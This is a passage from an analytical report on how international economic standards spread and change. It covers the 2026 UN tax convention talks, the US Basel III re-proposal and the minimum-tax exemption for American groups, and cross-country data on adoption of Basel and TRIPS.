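The disputes protocol is less advanced. Governments already settle many cases of double taxation through talks between their tax authorities, and the African Group wants such talks to be the only mechanism that every party to the protocol must accept. Many OECD members also want binding arbitration as an option, because they have found that the prospect of arbitration makes tax authorities settle. According to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), the African Group opposes arbitration even as an option. Nigeria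 made a similar objection to the OECD's deal in 2021.

### The positions in August 2026

At the fifth session, held in New York from 3 to 13 August, negotiators worked from full drafts for the first time. The fullest account is Tax Justice Network's *UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation (UNFCITC)* (2026). The group campaigns for the convention and is openly impatient with its European critics, but it reports their arguments in detail.

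| Issue | African Group | EU members and many other OECD states |
|---|---|---|
| Existing OECD standards | Negotiators should consider them but need not conform to them | The convention should complement them |
| Existing tax treaties | Parties must bring them into line | Parties should remain free to keep them |
| Decisions after the convention takes effect | Simple majority | Consensus |
| Reservations, by which a state joins but exempts itself from a provision | None | Allowed for at least some provisions |
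| Services protocol | Core rules bind every state that joins it | Each state chooses which of its treaties the protocol changes |

OECD members make three main arguments, the first of which is that the UN's work duplicates what exists elsewhere. The US delegate warned in 2024 that it would repeat other negotiations, according to the United Nations, and Germany said in August that a convention on administrative assistance already provided a comprehensive framework. This argument is strongest on information exchange, where challengers accept much of it. India said it had no intention of abandoning the OECD's forum. Brazil noted that countries had spent money to meet the forum's standards, and thought a conflicting UN standard would be enough to stop many from signing. Duplication is a weaker objection to the services protocol, because the OECD's own attempt to tax companies without a local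 presence has not taken effect.

The OECD and its members also appeal to expertise. The OECD has cited its "proven track record", according to ICIJ, the investigative journalists' network, and its members say that the UN texts use undefined terms. The criticism has some merit. Hongler (2025), in *Towards a UN Framework Convention on Tax Cooperation*, found that the first draft lacked precision, overlapped with existing frameworks and left crucial institutional questions open. In August, Kenya joined Switzerland and France in criticising a clause that would tax a "reasonable allocation of profits", because companies could argue that the profits reasonably belonged offshore. But despite the OECD's expertise, its critics do not see its estimates as neutral, and neither side trusts the other's figures. Tax Justice Network puts the gain from reallocating multinationals' profits at $500 billion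 a year, while a report from the International Chamber of Commerce predicted that a UN proposal would harm developing countries.

The argument for consensus is practical as well as political. A majority can adopt a text but cannot make a minority ratify it, and a country's right to tax a foreign company is worth less if the company's home country refuses to give relief for the tax. The African Group replies that consensus gives a few rich states a veto over rules that already favour them. South Centre's *SC Inputs on Workstream I* (2026) also supports simple-majority decisions.

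The African Group considers who wrote the existing rules reason enough to re-examine them. Kenya said the rules could not meet the mandate for "fully inclusive" cooperation because many countries had no part in writing them. The group also relies on the terms of reference, which the Assembly has already adopted, and treats attempts to add references to OECD standards as attempts to reopen a vote its opponents lost. In January 2026, US multinationals won an exemption from much of the minimum tax, which has given supporters of the UN convention another reason to distrust the OECD.

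The negotiations had become tense by the second week. European and African delegates had each offered an alternative services protocol, and the official in charge of the draft adopted neither. She reminded delegates that a majority could decide if consensus failed, and that a handful of OECD countries were not a majority. Belgium's delegate replied that dissenting countries then had no reason to contribute, and a few European delegations sat out part of the afternoon. The Swiss delegate pointed out that the draft had no majority behind it either, as the African Group also disliked it.

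### Nairobi, and the deadline of 2027

The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and is due to end on 10 December 2026. It started from a revised draft of the convention dated 16 November. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* says the draft meets some demands but leaves several of the most important questions open. In one change that favors OECD members, the draft no longer defines illicit financial flows. The August text had defined them to include tax avoidance, and Germany, among others, had objected that avoidance is legal. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a running log of the talks, calls the removal a setback.

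On the fourth day, governments debated harmful tax practices, the subject of the OECD's 1998 report. India proposed to define them by the damage they do to other countries' tax revenue, and the African Group wanted countries to be required to act against them. Switzerland, Belgium, Austria, Spain and Mexico opposed the stronger wording, according to Tax Justice Network. The draft would not require any country to abolish the practices it already has.

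On the fifth day, delegates returned to information exchange. The African Group wanted to remove the "foreseeably relevant" test, which Italy and Japan defended. Kenya argued that existing standards should adapt to the UN convention rather than the reverse. Ireland, speaking for the 27 EU members, closed the week by asking again for optional protocols and broad consensus. It also asked that any duty to modify existing commitments apply only to states that had explicitly accepted it. Neither side had moved far on the central questions since August.

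Three sessions remain in 2027, and Bajpai gives September 2027 as the date for submitting the texts to the General Assembly. The supporters probably have the votes to adopt a convention. If they adopt one without the EU's support, the wording will be stronger, but fewer of the treaty partners whose consent they need will join.

### What would count as fragmentation or renegotiation

Adoption in 2027 would not fragment the rules by itself. If Kenya joined the convention and the services protocol but Germany joined neither, the August draft would still let their existing tax treaty limit what Kenya could collect from German companies. To remove that limit, Kenya would have to persuade Germany to change the treaty or cancel it, as Zambia cancelled its treaty with Mauritius in 2020. The rules would fragment only if a sizeable group of states applied the UN rules while others kept to the OECD's,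 and companies paid tax twice on the same income because neither side recognised the other's claim. A few cases of double taxation would not be enough, since they already occur under the present system.

Renegotiation could happen in either forum. The OECD or the Inclusive Framework could amend its rules to let countries tax services without a physical presence, on terms that developing countries had asked for in writing. Or OECD members could ratify a UN convention with an effective duty to realign old treaties. The first pillar would have counted as renegotiation if it had taken effect. A convention that nearly every state joined, but that left existing treaties unchanged and made each important rule optional, would not count, because the OECD's standards would have survived alongside a new UN body.

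The absence of the United States affects these outcomes less than it may seem to, because neither Kenya nor Nigeria has an income tax treaty with it. No treaty therefore prevents either country from taxing the services that American companies sell directly to its residents. The risk of retaliation restrains them instead. The United States has threatened tariffs over other countries' digital taxes, and a UN protocol it has not joined would give Kenya and Nigeria no legal protection against them.

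## When founders stop following their own rules: bank capital and the minimum tax in 2025 and 2026

While outsiders were negotiating at the United Nations, founders loosened two of the standards they had written, though no excluded state had asked them to. The United States obtained an exemption for its multinationals from most of the global minimum tax, and its bank regulators proposed a weaker version of Basel III than they had in 2023. The EU and Britain postponed part of Basel III because of the American delay.

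### The two American proposals

In July 2023 the three federal agencies that supervise American banks proposed rules to carry out the final parts of Basel III, which the Basel Committee had agreed in 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) also cited the banking turmoil of that March, when several mid-sized banks failed. The rules would cover banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2023). Banks fought the plan. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reduced the planned increase in capital requirements for the biggest banks from 19% to 9%, according to Banking Dive, but the agencies never finalised either version. On 19 March 2026, under his successor, Michelle Bowman, they withdrew the 2023 proposals and issued new ones.

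Two law firm papers, Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) and Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026), compare the old and new plans. The 16% in the table is the agencies' own estimate, as reported by National Law Review.

| | July 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that must apply the full new approach | Those with $100bn or more in assets | Roughly those with $700bn or more: the eight US banks classed as globally systemic, and one other |
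| Projected change in required common equity | +16% for the banks affected | −4.8% for the largest banks |
| Output floor (Basel's limit on savings from internal models) | Included, at 72.5% | Removed |
| Risk weights on home mortgages | 20 percentage points above Basel's | Basel's own weights, for the largest banks |
| A bank's record of fraud and other operational losses | Could raise its requirement but not lower it | Has no effect |

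The 16% and 4.8% figures are not directly comparable because the later one includes changes to two other sets of rules. Freshfields reports that the new Basel III proposal alone would raise the largest banks' requirements by 1.4%. A lower surcharge on globally systemic banks would cut them by 3.8%, and changes to the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, which estimate each bank's losses in a severe recession, would cut them by a net 2.4%. The stress tests are an American addition to Basel, and the American surcharge is stricter than the international one, so most of the reduction comes from requirements that went beyond the club standard.

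The higher size threshold is not clearly a departure from Basel either, because the Basel standards apply to internationally active banks, and many American banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets do most of their business at home.

The proposal falls short of Basel in some provisions but may still be stricter overall. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), a staff member says the package is stricter than the Basel standard overall, even after all the adjustments. Barr, the only one of seven governors to vote against it, counted more than 20 material deviations below the standard. Both statements can be true, since the proposal is also stricter than Basel in places. Bowman said the largest deviation was the removal of banks' internal models for credit risk, which would leave American banks with higher requirements than foreign competitors. Developing-country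 critics of Basel II had objected to the same models, although nobody at the meeting mentioned their objections.

Barr's best example concerns trading. Basel's 72.5% floor also limits banks that use their own models for trading risk. The American proposal drops it and makes the standardised figure a ceiling on the trading requirement. Suppose an invented bank does nothing but trade and would need $10 billion of capital under the standardised method:

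- If its own model gives $6 billion, Basel requires $7.25 billion and the American proposal $6 billion.
- If its own model gives $12 billion, Basel requires $12 billion and the American proposal $10 billion.

The bank needs less capital under the American rule in both cases. Bowman defended the proposal in remarks on 12 March, saying that it extends the use of models only where the data are good enough and takes better account of how different positions offset one another (Federal Reserve, 2026).

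Supporters and critics also disagree about how much the reductions matter. Staff told the governors that requirements would remain at least as strict as before the pandemic, and that any increase in the probability of bank failures would be immaterial. Together with an earlier cut to the leverage requirement, the changes would lower required capital across the banking system by about $117 billion, a little under 6% of the core capital banks hold. Barr said in a speech published by the BIS that the eight globally systemic banks hold around 60% of the sector's assets. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* predicts that banks will respond to a lower leverage requirement by some mix of making payouts to shareholders and holding more assets with low risk weights.

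The agencies had not issued a final Basel rule by 6 December 2026. *Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) cites an official notice that schedules the vote for 10 December. Some related changes are already final, including the new leverage requirement and stress-test reforms that the Federal Reserve (2026) completed on 30 September.

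### The delays in the EU and Britain

The EU began applying most of the final Basel III rules in January 2025 but delayed the part on banks' trading books, the securities and derivatives they hold to trade. The European Commission postponed that part by a year in 2024 and by another year in June 2025, to January 2027. It argued that European banks would be at a disadvantage if they had to hold more capital against trading than their American competitors. In November 2025 it consulted on temporary relief that would limit the increase in required capital for three years after the rules took effect.

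In January 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the start of its whole package from January 2026 to January 2027, citing the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty about American plans. It later delayed the rules on internal models for trading until January 2028, because those rules matter most to banks that compete across borders. Freshfields attributes the European and British delays to the position in the United States.

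Barr warned that a weak American rule could start a "race to the bottom". The delays in the EU and Britain are some evidence that he is right about the mechanism, but both authorities postponed their rules rather than dropping them. They also did so before the March 2026 proposal, in response to the absence of an American rule rather than a weak one. A better test will come after the final American rule, when the EU and Britain have to decide whether to keep the output floor that the United States proposes to drop.

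These events also complicate Simmons's account of how bank rules spread. The size of the American market raised standards in the 1990s, but it held them back after 2023, when the EU and Britain copied the American delay to avoid putting their own banks at a cost disadvantage.

The Basel Committee can do little when members don't follow its rules. In May 2025 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee it, including officials from the jurisdictions that were late, repeated that they expected members to apply Basel III in full, consistently and as soon as possible. The Committee's strongest sanction is a poor grade in its published reviews. It judged the EU "materially non-compliant" in 2014, but the EU faced no penalty and kept some of the exemptions its reviewers had criticised.

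Bowman suggested that the Committee would also lose by pressing harder. She said she would question whether the United States should take part if the Committee demanded "blind adherence" regardless of national differences. Lisa Cook, another governor, said that American participation in such bodies helps American banks compete on equal terms. She too voted to publish the proposals, so she supported the Committee without insisting on its exact text.

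### The American exemption from the minimum tax

The United States helped negotiate the 15% minimum tax in 2021, but Congress never adopted it. American companies pay tax on their foreign profits under an older, looser American system. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. The House then passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes it considered unfair to Americans. The House counted one part of the minimum tax among those unfair taxes.

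On 28 June 2025 the G7 governments announced an understanding that groups with an American parent would be exempt from most of the minimum tax and that the United States would drop the retaliatory tax. Congress removed that tax from the bill within days. The Inclusive Framework agreed the detailed "side-by-side" arrangement on 5 January 2026, and it applies to financial years starting in or after that month.

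The minimum tax gives governments three chances to collect. The low-tax country can charge its own domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect the difference, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it. The side-by-side arrangement exempts groups with an American parent from the second and third of these charges, on both their American and foreign profits. A low-tax country's domestic top-up tax still applies to them, and foreign groups remain liable for the minimum tax on the profits of their American subsidiaries. Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their tax systems meet certain conditions, but only the United States qualified when the arrangement began.

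Suppose a German group and an American group each earn $100 million in a country with a 5% corporate tax. The example ignores the deduction that the minimum tax allows for payroll and physical assets.

| | German group | American group |
|---|---|---|
| **If the country has a domestic top-up tax** | | |
| Tax paid to the country | $15m | $15m |
| **If it has no top-up tax** | | |
| Tax paid to the country | $5m | $5m |
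| Minimum tax paid elsewhere | $10m to Germany | None |
| Tax paid under the American system | None | Between $0 and $8.1m |
| Total | $15m | Between $5m and $13.1m |

The last two rows show a range because the United States generally combines a group's foreign profits when it calculates the tax. From 2026 it charges an effective 12.6% on most of them and gives a credit for 90% of the foreign tax paid. On these profits alone, the American group would owe $12.6 million less a credit of $4.5 million, or $8.1 million. But if it earned another $100 million in a country with a 25% tax, it would owe $25.2 million on the combined profits and have credits of $27 million, so it would pay the United States nothing on them. The OECD's minimum tax does not allow this averaging, because it tests each country separately.

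### How rule-takers responded

Members of the Inclusive Framework, including developing countries, accepted the arrangement by consensus, probably partly because they could still collect top-up tax before other countries did. Vietnam, Barbados and the United Arab Emirates had introduced domestic top-up taxes by 2025, and those taxes still apply to American groups. The package also lets countries offer, within limits, certain incentives linked to spending or production without triggering a top-up. Tax holidays do not qualify, so the concession is worth less to countries such as Sri Lanka that relied on them.

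The exemption gives low-tax countries that compete for American investment a new reason to repeal their top-up taxes, or not to introduce them. Before the exemption, a group would generally have owed the tax to some government anyway, so a low-tax country gave up little by collecting it. Now an American group may pay less in total if the country has no top-up tax.

That reason may not be strong enough. In the example, the country collects $30 million from the two groups with a top-up tax and $10 million without it. Even if the American group left because of the tax, the country would still collect $15 million from the German group, more than it would collect from both without the tax. Repeal makes more sense where most large investors are American, or where the jobs they bring are worth more than the tax.

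The response was more hostile outside the Inclusive Framework's meetings. Supporters of the UN convention treated the exemption as evidence that the OECD's largest member could get terms that objectors such as Kenya and Nigeria could not.

### Do founders do more damage than outsiders?

The evidence for blaming founders is fairly strong. No campaign by states outside the Basel Committee has removed anything as important as the output floor from American rules, and no critic of the minimum tax in Africa or Asia has exempted as much corporate profit from two of its three collection rules as the US exemption does. Low-tax countries' main reason to adopt the standard was the threat that other countries would tax the profits instead, and the exemption weakens that threat. Founders can also put pressure on others to follow their example, as the trading-book delays suggest, because their departures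 affect competition between banks, whereas a small country that leaves out the same rule puts no bank in London or Frankfurt at a disadvantage.

A less worrying possibility is that outsiders do less damage because they have less power, and their largest challenge in tax, the UN convention, is unfinished. If many states applied the convention's rules after 2027 and these conflicted with the OECD's, the comparison could change. Founders' withdrawals are also easier to see, because American agencies publish their departures from Basel in hundreds of pages, while supervisors elsewhere can leave a capital rule unenforced without announcing it.

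Defenders of the concessions argue that flexibility keeps the founding states in the agreements. The American bank proposal departs from the 2017 agreement, but it would end almost a decade in which the United States had not carried that agreement out. The tax exemption removed an immediate threat of retaliation against countries that apply the minimum tax, and left their rules in force for companies from everywhere else. The OECD's campaign against tax havens is a precedent, since its rules on exchanging information survived the American reversal of 2001 and later spread to most of the world.

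The weakness of this argument is that it can justify almost any exemption. If a state can get one by threatening to leave or retaliate, other large states have reason to make threats too, and states too small to threaten anyone have less reason to think the rules are fair. Flexibility can also delay agreement, as in the haven campaign, where two decades passed between the American reversal and an international agreement on a minimum tax rate.

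It is too early to say which side is right, partly because nobody knows what the United States would have done without these concessions. Bowman's remark about leaving was hypothetical, and the House could have passed its retaliatory tax even if the G7 had offered less. The flexibility argument would be weaker if other large economies sought similar tax exemptions or low-tax countries began to repeal their top-up taxes. If the EU and Britain applied the trading-book rules as currently scheduled despite a looser American version, that would support it. The tax evidence will take longer, since companies generally have until March 2028 to file minimum-tax returns for 2026, and the Inclusive Framework has given itself until 2029 to review how the arrangement is working.

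## What cross-country data show about adoption on paper and in practice

Much of the evidence on how far rule-takers have adopted Basel comes from the *FSI Survey* by the Financial Stability Institute, a branch of the BIS. Supervisors outside both the Basel Committee and the EU report their progress on each part of Basel II and Basel III. In 2013 the institute published answers from 74 jurisdictions.

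### How much of Basel countries adopted

Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, used these surveys to track 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee from 2004 to 2015. They divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight. A country scored one point for each component on which it had published a final rule, even if the rule was not yet in force. By 2015, 71 jurisdictions had adopted at least one component of Basel II, but the average score was only 3.5 out of ten. For Basel III, 41 had adopted at least one component, and the average score was 1.3 out of eight.

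Fifty-nine jurisdictions had Basel II rules on credit risk and 57 had them on operational risk, but only 38 had them on market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets. Only 19 let banks use their own models for any type of risk, a number that had not grown since 2010. Adoption of Basel III was just as uneven.

| Component of Basel III | Jurisdictions with a final rule, 2015 |
|---|---|
| New definition of capital | 34 |
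| Conservation buffer | 24 |
| 30-day liquidity rule | 21 |
| Countercyclical buffer (extra capital during credit booms) | 16 |
| Extra requirements for nationally important banks | 15 |
| Leverage ratio | 13 |
| Capital against the failure of trading partners | 10 |
| Surcharge on globally important banks | 1 |

The averages make adoption look shallower than it was, partly because they include countries that adopted nothing. The 71 adopters of Basel II had about five of the ten components each. Several components are alternatives to one another, so a country that chose one simple method for each of the three types of risk, and added the rules on supervision and disclosure, would score five and have a complete version of Basel II. The Committee accepts such choices. According to a BIS summary, the Committee and its consultative group said in a joint statement of November 2019 that they did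 not expect even internationally active banks to use internal models. Adoption was still selective, because only 39 of the 71 adopters had taken something from each of Basel II's three parts (capital, supervision and disclosure).

On the other hand, the survey may exaggerate adoption, because answering is voluntary and, as Jones and Zeitz acknowledge, regulators who are adopting the standards may be more likely to reply. No outside party verifies the answers, although spot checks of national laws have generally matched them.

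By May 2018, according to Hohl and colleagues, 60 of the 100 jurisdictions in their survey had moved to Basel III's capital rules, 10 used Basel II and 30 were still on Basel I. The survey's sample differed from the one used in 2015, which may explain some of the apparent rapid progress between the two years. The 2018 survey included 20 EU members, which have to follow EU law, and 31 of the 60 Basel III jurisdictions were European. Outside Europe, 29 of 67 jurisdictions had moved to Basel III. Of the 100 jurisdictions, 97 had modified the capital rules, but modifications can make rules stricter, and 18 of the 60 on Basel III had set minimum ratios above Basel's.

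Jones and Zeitz attribute selective adoption largely to the complexity of the standards. The leverage ratio doesn't fit that explanation well, because it is simple but few jurisdictions had adopted it by 2018. One possible reason is that it would have made no difference to many banks. A 3% leverage ratio matters only if a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%. A bank that mostly makes ordinary company loans might have an average weight of 80%, so the 8% rule already requires capital worth 6.4% of its assets. Failing to adopt the leverage ratio is more serious where banks can use their own models to lower their risk weights. Of the 40 Basel III countries that allowed this, 24 had an older limit on how much the models could reduce required capital and six had the leverage ratio, which left ten with neither.

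The Basel Committee's own members have also been slow to implement the harder parts of Basel III. The Committee reports that by 30 September 2026, three-quarters of its members had published all the final Basel III rules, but only 47% had them fully in force. About 85% had the output floor and the new credit-risk rules in force, while just over 40% had the market-risk rules in force. Non-members had also tended to leave out market risk when they adopted Basel II.

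### Which countries adopted more

Jones and Zeitz also ran regressions to see which countries adopted most, using Basel II adoption in 2008 and Basel III adoption in 2015. The most consistent predictor was financial depth, measured as credit to the private sector relative to GDP. A country with a ratio one standard deviation higher, or about 39 percentage points of GDP, had adopted around two more components of Basel II and 0.3 more of Basel III.

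Countries with at least one bank operating abroad had 1.15 more components of Basel II and 0.76 more of Basel III than other countries of similar financial depth, though the Basel II result is statistically weak. Countries with better general regulation had more components of Basel II but not of Basel III. Neither the share of foreign banks in a country nor the amount of capital its banks already held made a clear difference. The finding on capital suggests that most countries were not held back by the cost of raising more.

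The number of supervisors per bank also had no measurable effect, which doesn't fit the view that complexity deters countries with few staff. Poor data may explain this result. China reported 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand seven, so the two countries probably counted different things. Many poorer countries also lacked data, so Jones and Zeitz usually tested one or two factors at a time alongside financial depth. A factor that seems to matter could therefore reflect the effect of another that they left out.

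*Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz 2019), a later study by the same researchers, examined which foreign connections matter. It compared each country's Basel II adoption with the average among the countries it was linked to. If a country's banks operated in two others, one that had adopted two components and one that had adopted six, its score for that link was four. The study tested four kinds of link and included trade to check that it was not simply measuring openness.

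| Link between two countries | 2008 (96 countries) | 2013 (65 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| One country's banks operate in the other | 0.57 more components for each extra one in the host countries | No clear effect |
| Their supervisors belong to the same professional network | 1.09 more for each extra one among fellow members | No clear effect |
| They compete for capital (same credit rating) | No clear effect | 0.83 more for every three extra among competitors |
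| The other country's banks operate in this one | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| They trade heavily | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Jones and Zeitz attribute the change between the two years to the Committee's enlargement in 2009. Countries such as Brazil and China, which had large banks abroad, had joined, and the smaller economies still outside were more concerned with attracting investment. For 2008, the network result is more robust than the result for banks abroad, because only the network result held up under a different statistical method.

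These findings fit Simmons's theory fairly well, since states with less foreign business at stake seem to have adopted less. The network result suggests another cause, since supervisors who meet regularly may copy one another for professional reasons, as they seem to have done in West Africa. But all of these results are correlations. Supervisors in the same network may adopt similar rules because they often face similar problems, and foreign regulators may admit a country's banks because it already has good rules.

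### Mock compliance

Neither study measured whether banks obeyed the rules. A country can adopt the rules while its banks fall well short of them. For example, a hypothetical bank with $100 million of risk-weighted loans and $10 million of capital has a ratio of 10%, above the 8% minimum. If $4 million of the loans will never be repaid and the supervisor lets the bank ignore this, the reported ratio stays at 10%. Writing off those loans would leave $6 million of capital against $96 million of loans, a ratio of about 6.3%. The country's survey score would be the same whether or not the supervisor made the bank recognize the loss.

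Case studies suggest where practice is likely to fall short of adoption on paper. Powerful family-owned banks in Malaysia and Thailand strongly resisted disclosure rules that would have revealed how much they lent to related companies, according to research by Andrew Walter cited in Jones and Zeitz (2017). In francophone West Africa, the regional banking commission lacked the power to make banks correct violations, so ambitious rules there may have changed less than the adoption counts imply.

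Jones and Zeitz note that researchers have documented mock compliance among Committee members as well as rule-takers, and they cite Hyoung-kyu Chey's study of "cosmetic compliance" in Japan between 1998 and 2003. Even without deception, the same capital ratio can mean different things at different banks. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, published in July 2026, reports wide differences in how the largest banks calculate risk-weighted assets, although stricter required ratios may partly make up for more lenient calculations.

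### Medicines: how often governments use their rights

Researchers studying TRIPS have mostly counted how often governments use the agreement's exceptions. Nearly all the counts rely on a database built up from scattered records by Medicines Law & Policy, a research group that favours wider use of the exceptions. The group's *New Database Documents the Power of TRIPS Flexibilities* explains that procurement papers held by UNICEF and other agencies showed that governments regularly relied on the exceptions to buy generic HIV drugs.

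The totals depend heavily on what the researchers accept as a case. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* ('t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) counts 176 possible uses by 89 countries between 2001 and 2016. *Investigation No. 332–596, COVID–19 Diagnostics and Therapeutics* ('t Hoen, 2023) gives a total of 172 for a longer period, so the group had evidently removed or reclassified some cases and added others.

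*TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, 't Hoen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count, with 199 cases from 2001 to 2024. A case can be a request from a company or campaign group, or a government's announcement that it intends to act. Of the 199 cases, 149 concerned compulsory licences and 46 were uses of the extra time that the least developed countries have for medicines. Governments issued a licence in 91 of the 149 licensing cases, but they did not always buy the medicine under that licence.

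Most WTO members have compulsory licensing in their patent laws, but they rarely use it. Wang (2026), in *Pharmaceutical access in medical security systems and health policy mobilization*, followed 103 low- and middle-income WTO members over the same period and found at least one licensing event in 110 of 2,276 country-years, or about 5%. Events were more likely where fewer people with HIV were receiving treatment and where the Global Fund, an international health financier, gave more money for HIV. National income and health spending had no consistent effect. Wang found no reliable sign that HIV licences raised treatment coverage, and presents all these results as associations.

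A count of licences doesn't measure the effect of threatening to issue one. 't Hoen identified 27 licences that governments or others proposed but never carried out. In 16 of those cases, the drug company cut its price, licensed the drug voluntarily or promised not to enforce its patent. Some companies might have done so anyway, but governments can still use a right they seldom exercise to bargain.

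Rich countries' share of licensing cases rose from 15% in 2005–2014 to 54% in 2015–2024, according to Dunn and colleagues, mainly because of Covid and expensive drugs for cancer and rare diseases. Germany and Canada changed their patent laws during the pandemic to issue licences quickly. These changes probably make the Doha Declaration's reading of TRIPS more secure, since some of the founders now have their own reasons to keep it.

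Some of the least developed countries had stricter laws than TRIPS required of them, which is the opposite of shallow adoption. Between 2004 and 2009, 27 of the 33 least developed countries then in the WTO invoked their right not to grant or enforce patents on medicines. Dunn and colleagues point out that this right is especially useful to countries whose laws already comply with TRIPS. In those countries, drug companies received less protection in practice than the law provided, but WTO rules allowed this, so it was not mock compliance.

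It is less clear why poor states passed such laws. 't Hoen mentions pressure from the United States and the EU, often at the request of drug companies, and trade deals that go beyond TRIPS. These explanations fit middle-income countries with sizeable drug markets better than the poorest countries. A small patent office might also copy a foreign law because drafting its own is difficult, as some bank supervisors do with Basel rules. The counts of exceptions do not show which of these reasons mattered.

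### Why the minimum tax is harder to measure

In tax, whether a government signed an agreement is a poor guide to what it enacted. Kenya and Nigeria refused the 2021 deal but enacted a minimum tax, while the United States joined but did not enact the deal's minimum tax. Even a count of national laws would combine rich countries that want to tax their own multinationals' foreign profits with low-tax countries that want to stop others from doing so.

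Revenue is not a simple measure of depth either. A developing country that already taxes large companies at an effective 25% would collect nothing from a 15% minimum, however well it enforced the rule. If the tax leads companies to stop moving profits to havens, poorer countries will gain through their ordinary corporate tax receipts, and top-up revenue in the havens will fall. Researchers would need to compare total corporate tax before and after the change in similar countries with and without the tax. Because returns arrive late and the American exemption has changed the rules, a reliable comparison will not be possible for some time.

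### Durable or merely uncontested?

Many countries have adopted Basel standards, but often without the harder parts. Because countries outside the Basel Committee are free to leave those parts out, they have little reason to build a rival standard, but also little reason to defend the existing one. The absence of a challenge is therefore weak evidence that they support it.

There is some evidence of durability. Outsiders went on adopting Basel rules after the 2008 crisis had discredited parts of Basel II, and countries that had adopted more of Basel II also adopted more of Basel III, even after Jones and Zeitz controlled for financial depth. But their data are not well suited to detecting reversals. Jones and Zeitz worked out adoption in earlier years from the dates that supervisors later gave for each rule, so a rule that a country adopted and then dropped before the survey would probably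 not appear in the data.

The standard is probably durable in countries whose banks operate abroad or compete for foreign capital, but in many others it has probably just not been challenged. The founders' retreat from parts of Basel III will help to test this, because outsiders that adopted the rules mainly to match the countries their banks deal with can now loosen them with less risk to their reputation. Outsiders that keep the stricter versions probably value the rules for their own sake.

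## Comparing the cases: what separates survival, renegotiation and fragmentation

Adoption counts show how far a standard spread, but not why founders rewrote some rules and kept others. The histories of bank capital, patents and tax include at least eight episodes, which differ on six conditions that could explain the outcomes.

| Episode | Market access at stake | Cost of compliance | Partial adoption | Credible rival forum | Founders united | Seats offered | Outcome |
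|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I's OECD test, 1988–2004 | Some, through the price of loans | None for borrowers | Impossible | No | Yes | No | Renegotiated, late |
| Basel II and III outside the Committee, since 2004 | High for a few states, low for many | High for the complex parts | Easy | No | Until about 2023 | To large economies in 2009 | Selective adoption |
| TRIPS and medicines, 2001–2005 | High | High | Hard | No | Mostly | Already members | Renegotiated |
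| TRIPS and Covid, 2020–2022 | High | High | Hard | No | No | Already members | Renegotiated narrowly |
| Tax-haven list, 1998–2001 | High, if the OECD had imposed sanctions | High | Hard | No | No | No | Renegotiated |
| Exchange of tax information, since 2009 | High | Moderate | Easy at first, then hard | No | Mostly | Yes | Survived largely intact |
| First pillar, since 2021 | Low | Moderate | Impossible | From 2023 | No | Yes | Not in force |
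| Minimum tax, since 2021 | Low, but with revenue at risk | Low to moderate | Possible | From 2023 | No | Yes | Survived, with an exemption for a founder |

The entries are judgements. "Partial adoption" means what a rule-taker could leave out without a penalty. The OECD test is unusual because it applied to the banks that lent, not the countries that borrowed, so Brazil could not opt out of a risk weight that German banks used. None of the eight episodes has ended in fragmentation, so they provide only suggestive evidence of what prevents it.

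### Comparing episodes in pairs

The tax-haven list and the later exchange of information are the closest pair of cases, because the OECD pressed many of the same governments for similar information. Most havens avoided giving much up the first time and gave in the second time. Neither campaign faced a rival forum, so a rival cannot explain the difference. The offer of seats cannot explain it either, because it came only after the havens made their promises. Three other conditions changed: compliance cost less, the founders were more united, and the threat to market access was more believable.

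The order of events helps to separate the effect of the founders' unity from that of the threat to banks' income. The havens made their promises within weeks of the founders uniting, but the agreements that followed exposed few clients. Automatic exchange came only after the American law of 2010 threatened foreign banks' income from the United States. Unity among the founders may have been enough to win promises, but changing banks' behaviour seems to have required a direct threat to their business.

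A split among founders weakens a standard that they still have to enforce jointly, but it can leave existing law untouched. At the WTO, the founders were openly split over the Covid waiver, yet the challengers won less than they had at Doha. The WTO normally decides by consensus, so one determined founder can block a change to a rule already in force. The haven list's sanctions, by contrast, depended on the founders acting together, and the largest of them could stop the campaign by dropping out.

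Basel and TRIPS differ most in how easily a state can adopt only part of the standard. Bank regulators could leave out internal models, but governments that disliked drug patents had to argue for a change in the rule. Similarly, within Basel, the Committee eventually removed the OECD test, which outsiders could not avoid, but limited internal models only after banks in the founding countries had failed. But poor countries could not avoid the credit ratings that replaced the OECD test either, and their objections did not get the ratings removed. An easy opt-out seems to reduce demands for change, but the lack of one does not ensure that those demands succeed.

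The effect of offering seats can be compared within the OECD, which offered equal membership in both its transparency forum and the Inclusive Framework. India and Brazil spoke up for the forum at the UN tax talks in August 2026, while the African Group wants the UN convention to take over much of the Framework's work. The responses probably differ because the two bodies deal with different problems. Information exchange can help any government that is able to use the data, but the Framework was dividing the right to tax a given amount of profit, so one member's gain was largely another's loss. A seat is worth less in that kind of negotiation if the largest members have already set the terms.

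Kenya and Nigeria help test whether cost affects a country's decision to accept a standard. Both refused the two-pillar deal but later enacted a minimum tax, which brings in revenue, whereas the first pillar would have required Kenya to give up its digital tax. Both pillars came from the same forum, so each country had the same representation in each case. But refusing the minimum tax would have left the revenue to other countries, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of cost from that of the outside option, meaning what a country gets if it refuses.

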